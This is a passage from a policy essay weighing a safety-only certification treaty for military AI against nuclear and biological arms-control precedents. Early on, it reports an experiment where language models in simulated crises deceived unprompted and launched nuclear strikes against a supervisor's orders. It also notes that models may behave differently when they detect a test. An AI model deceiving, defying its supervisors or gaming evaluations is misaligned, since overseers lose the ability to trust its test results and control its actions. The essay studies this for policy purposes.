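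*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers a partial reply, which is that training an advanced model takes expensive hardware and a great deal of energy, and outsiders can monitor both. Such monitoring may help enforce a limit on training, but safety-only certification sets no such limit. Monitoring also would not show whether the finished model was reliable, and the software in a small drone may need little computing power to train.

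Finally, an advanced AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a cooling pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 12 language models took part in simulated crises. The researchers observed unprompted deception and even nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. If a newer model passed the same test, it might be safer, or it might have recognised the simulation.

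This problem does not affect all military AI. A simple program that sorts radar signals cannot recognize a test. It may still fail in battle after passing every test, because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not try. The earthquakes and floods that reactor designers worry about occur regardless of a plant's weaknesses.

### Would states accept it, and would it help?

Supporters of safety-only certification could argue that it is the only kind of treaty the major military powers might accept, because it would not require them to give up any weapons. The Convention's requirements were similarly mild, and every country with a civil power reactor except Iran joined. A treaty with strict limits might attract only states with few weapons to give up.

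The record on military AI gives this argument less support. Neither China nor Russia had endorsed the Political Declaration by late 2024, although it does not limit weapons either. The declaration was an American project, and a treaty negotiated by all sides might do better, but the United States and Russia both voted against even informal UN exchanges on military AI in 2025.

Supporters have a stronger case when they say a treaty could strengthen national regulators, as Chinese and Pakistani officials said the Convention had helped do in their countries. A defence ministry that had to describe its testing authority to dozens of governments might create one if it had none, or add staff to an existing one. The authority's engineers would also meet foreign colleagues with the same problems.

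Peer review might not have prevented the Pentagon's independent testing office from losing about half its staff in 2025. Under a military AI convention, the Pentagon would have had to mention the cut in a national report, but American officials had already been willing to make it publicly. Foreign questions are more likely to help where a government has not yet decided what sort of regulator it wants.

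Regular meetings might also make later cooperation easier. RAND argues that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on permissive action links, and that a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Even a routine review of procedures would introduce each side's weapons testers to one another. But the Convention's parties did not accept the Swiss amendment even after years of such contact, so supporters should not count on a mild treaty becoming stricter.

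### Vouching for what nobody has checked

Opponents would say that a certificate gives too much assurance, because a national authority would be vouching for a weapon on evidence that no other country could check.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, shows what can happen when a security treaty relies on governments' own accounts. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that the treaty's procedures never detected, until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' confidential information.

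Supporters can fairly reply that the Soviet Union lied to hide weapons that the treaty banned, whereas a state under safety-only certification could build what it liked and would have less to hide. But such a state would still have a motive to conceal faults, and its rivals would have no better way to find them.

A misleading certificate could also do harm. A commander might trust a certified system more than its test results justified and give people less time to check its decisions. A government under pressure to accept a restraint obligation could point to its certificates and say that the problem was under control. It can use this excuse even where a limit is within reach, though supporters of certification might reply that the choice is often between certification and nothing, since limits are hard to keep too. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear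 warheads, expired in February 2026.

Better checking would weaken the opponents' case. Krawec suggests a public database of news, company announcements and research papers about AI, which outsiders could build without any government's permission. A similar database for military AI could help reviewers spot a report that left out a well-known accident. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss audits whose results other parties could verify. They warn that a state helping to develop such a method could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance, although publishing the code would make this harder.

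The treaty could also limit an authority to certifying specific facts about a system rather than declaring it safe. For a drone, the authority could attest that it had tested the current software under jamming, that the drone had met a stated standard and that nobody had waived a test. A leaked test record or an inquiry after an accident could show that one of these statements was false, whereas a ministry could defend a general claim of safety almost indefinitely.
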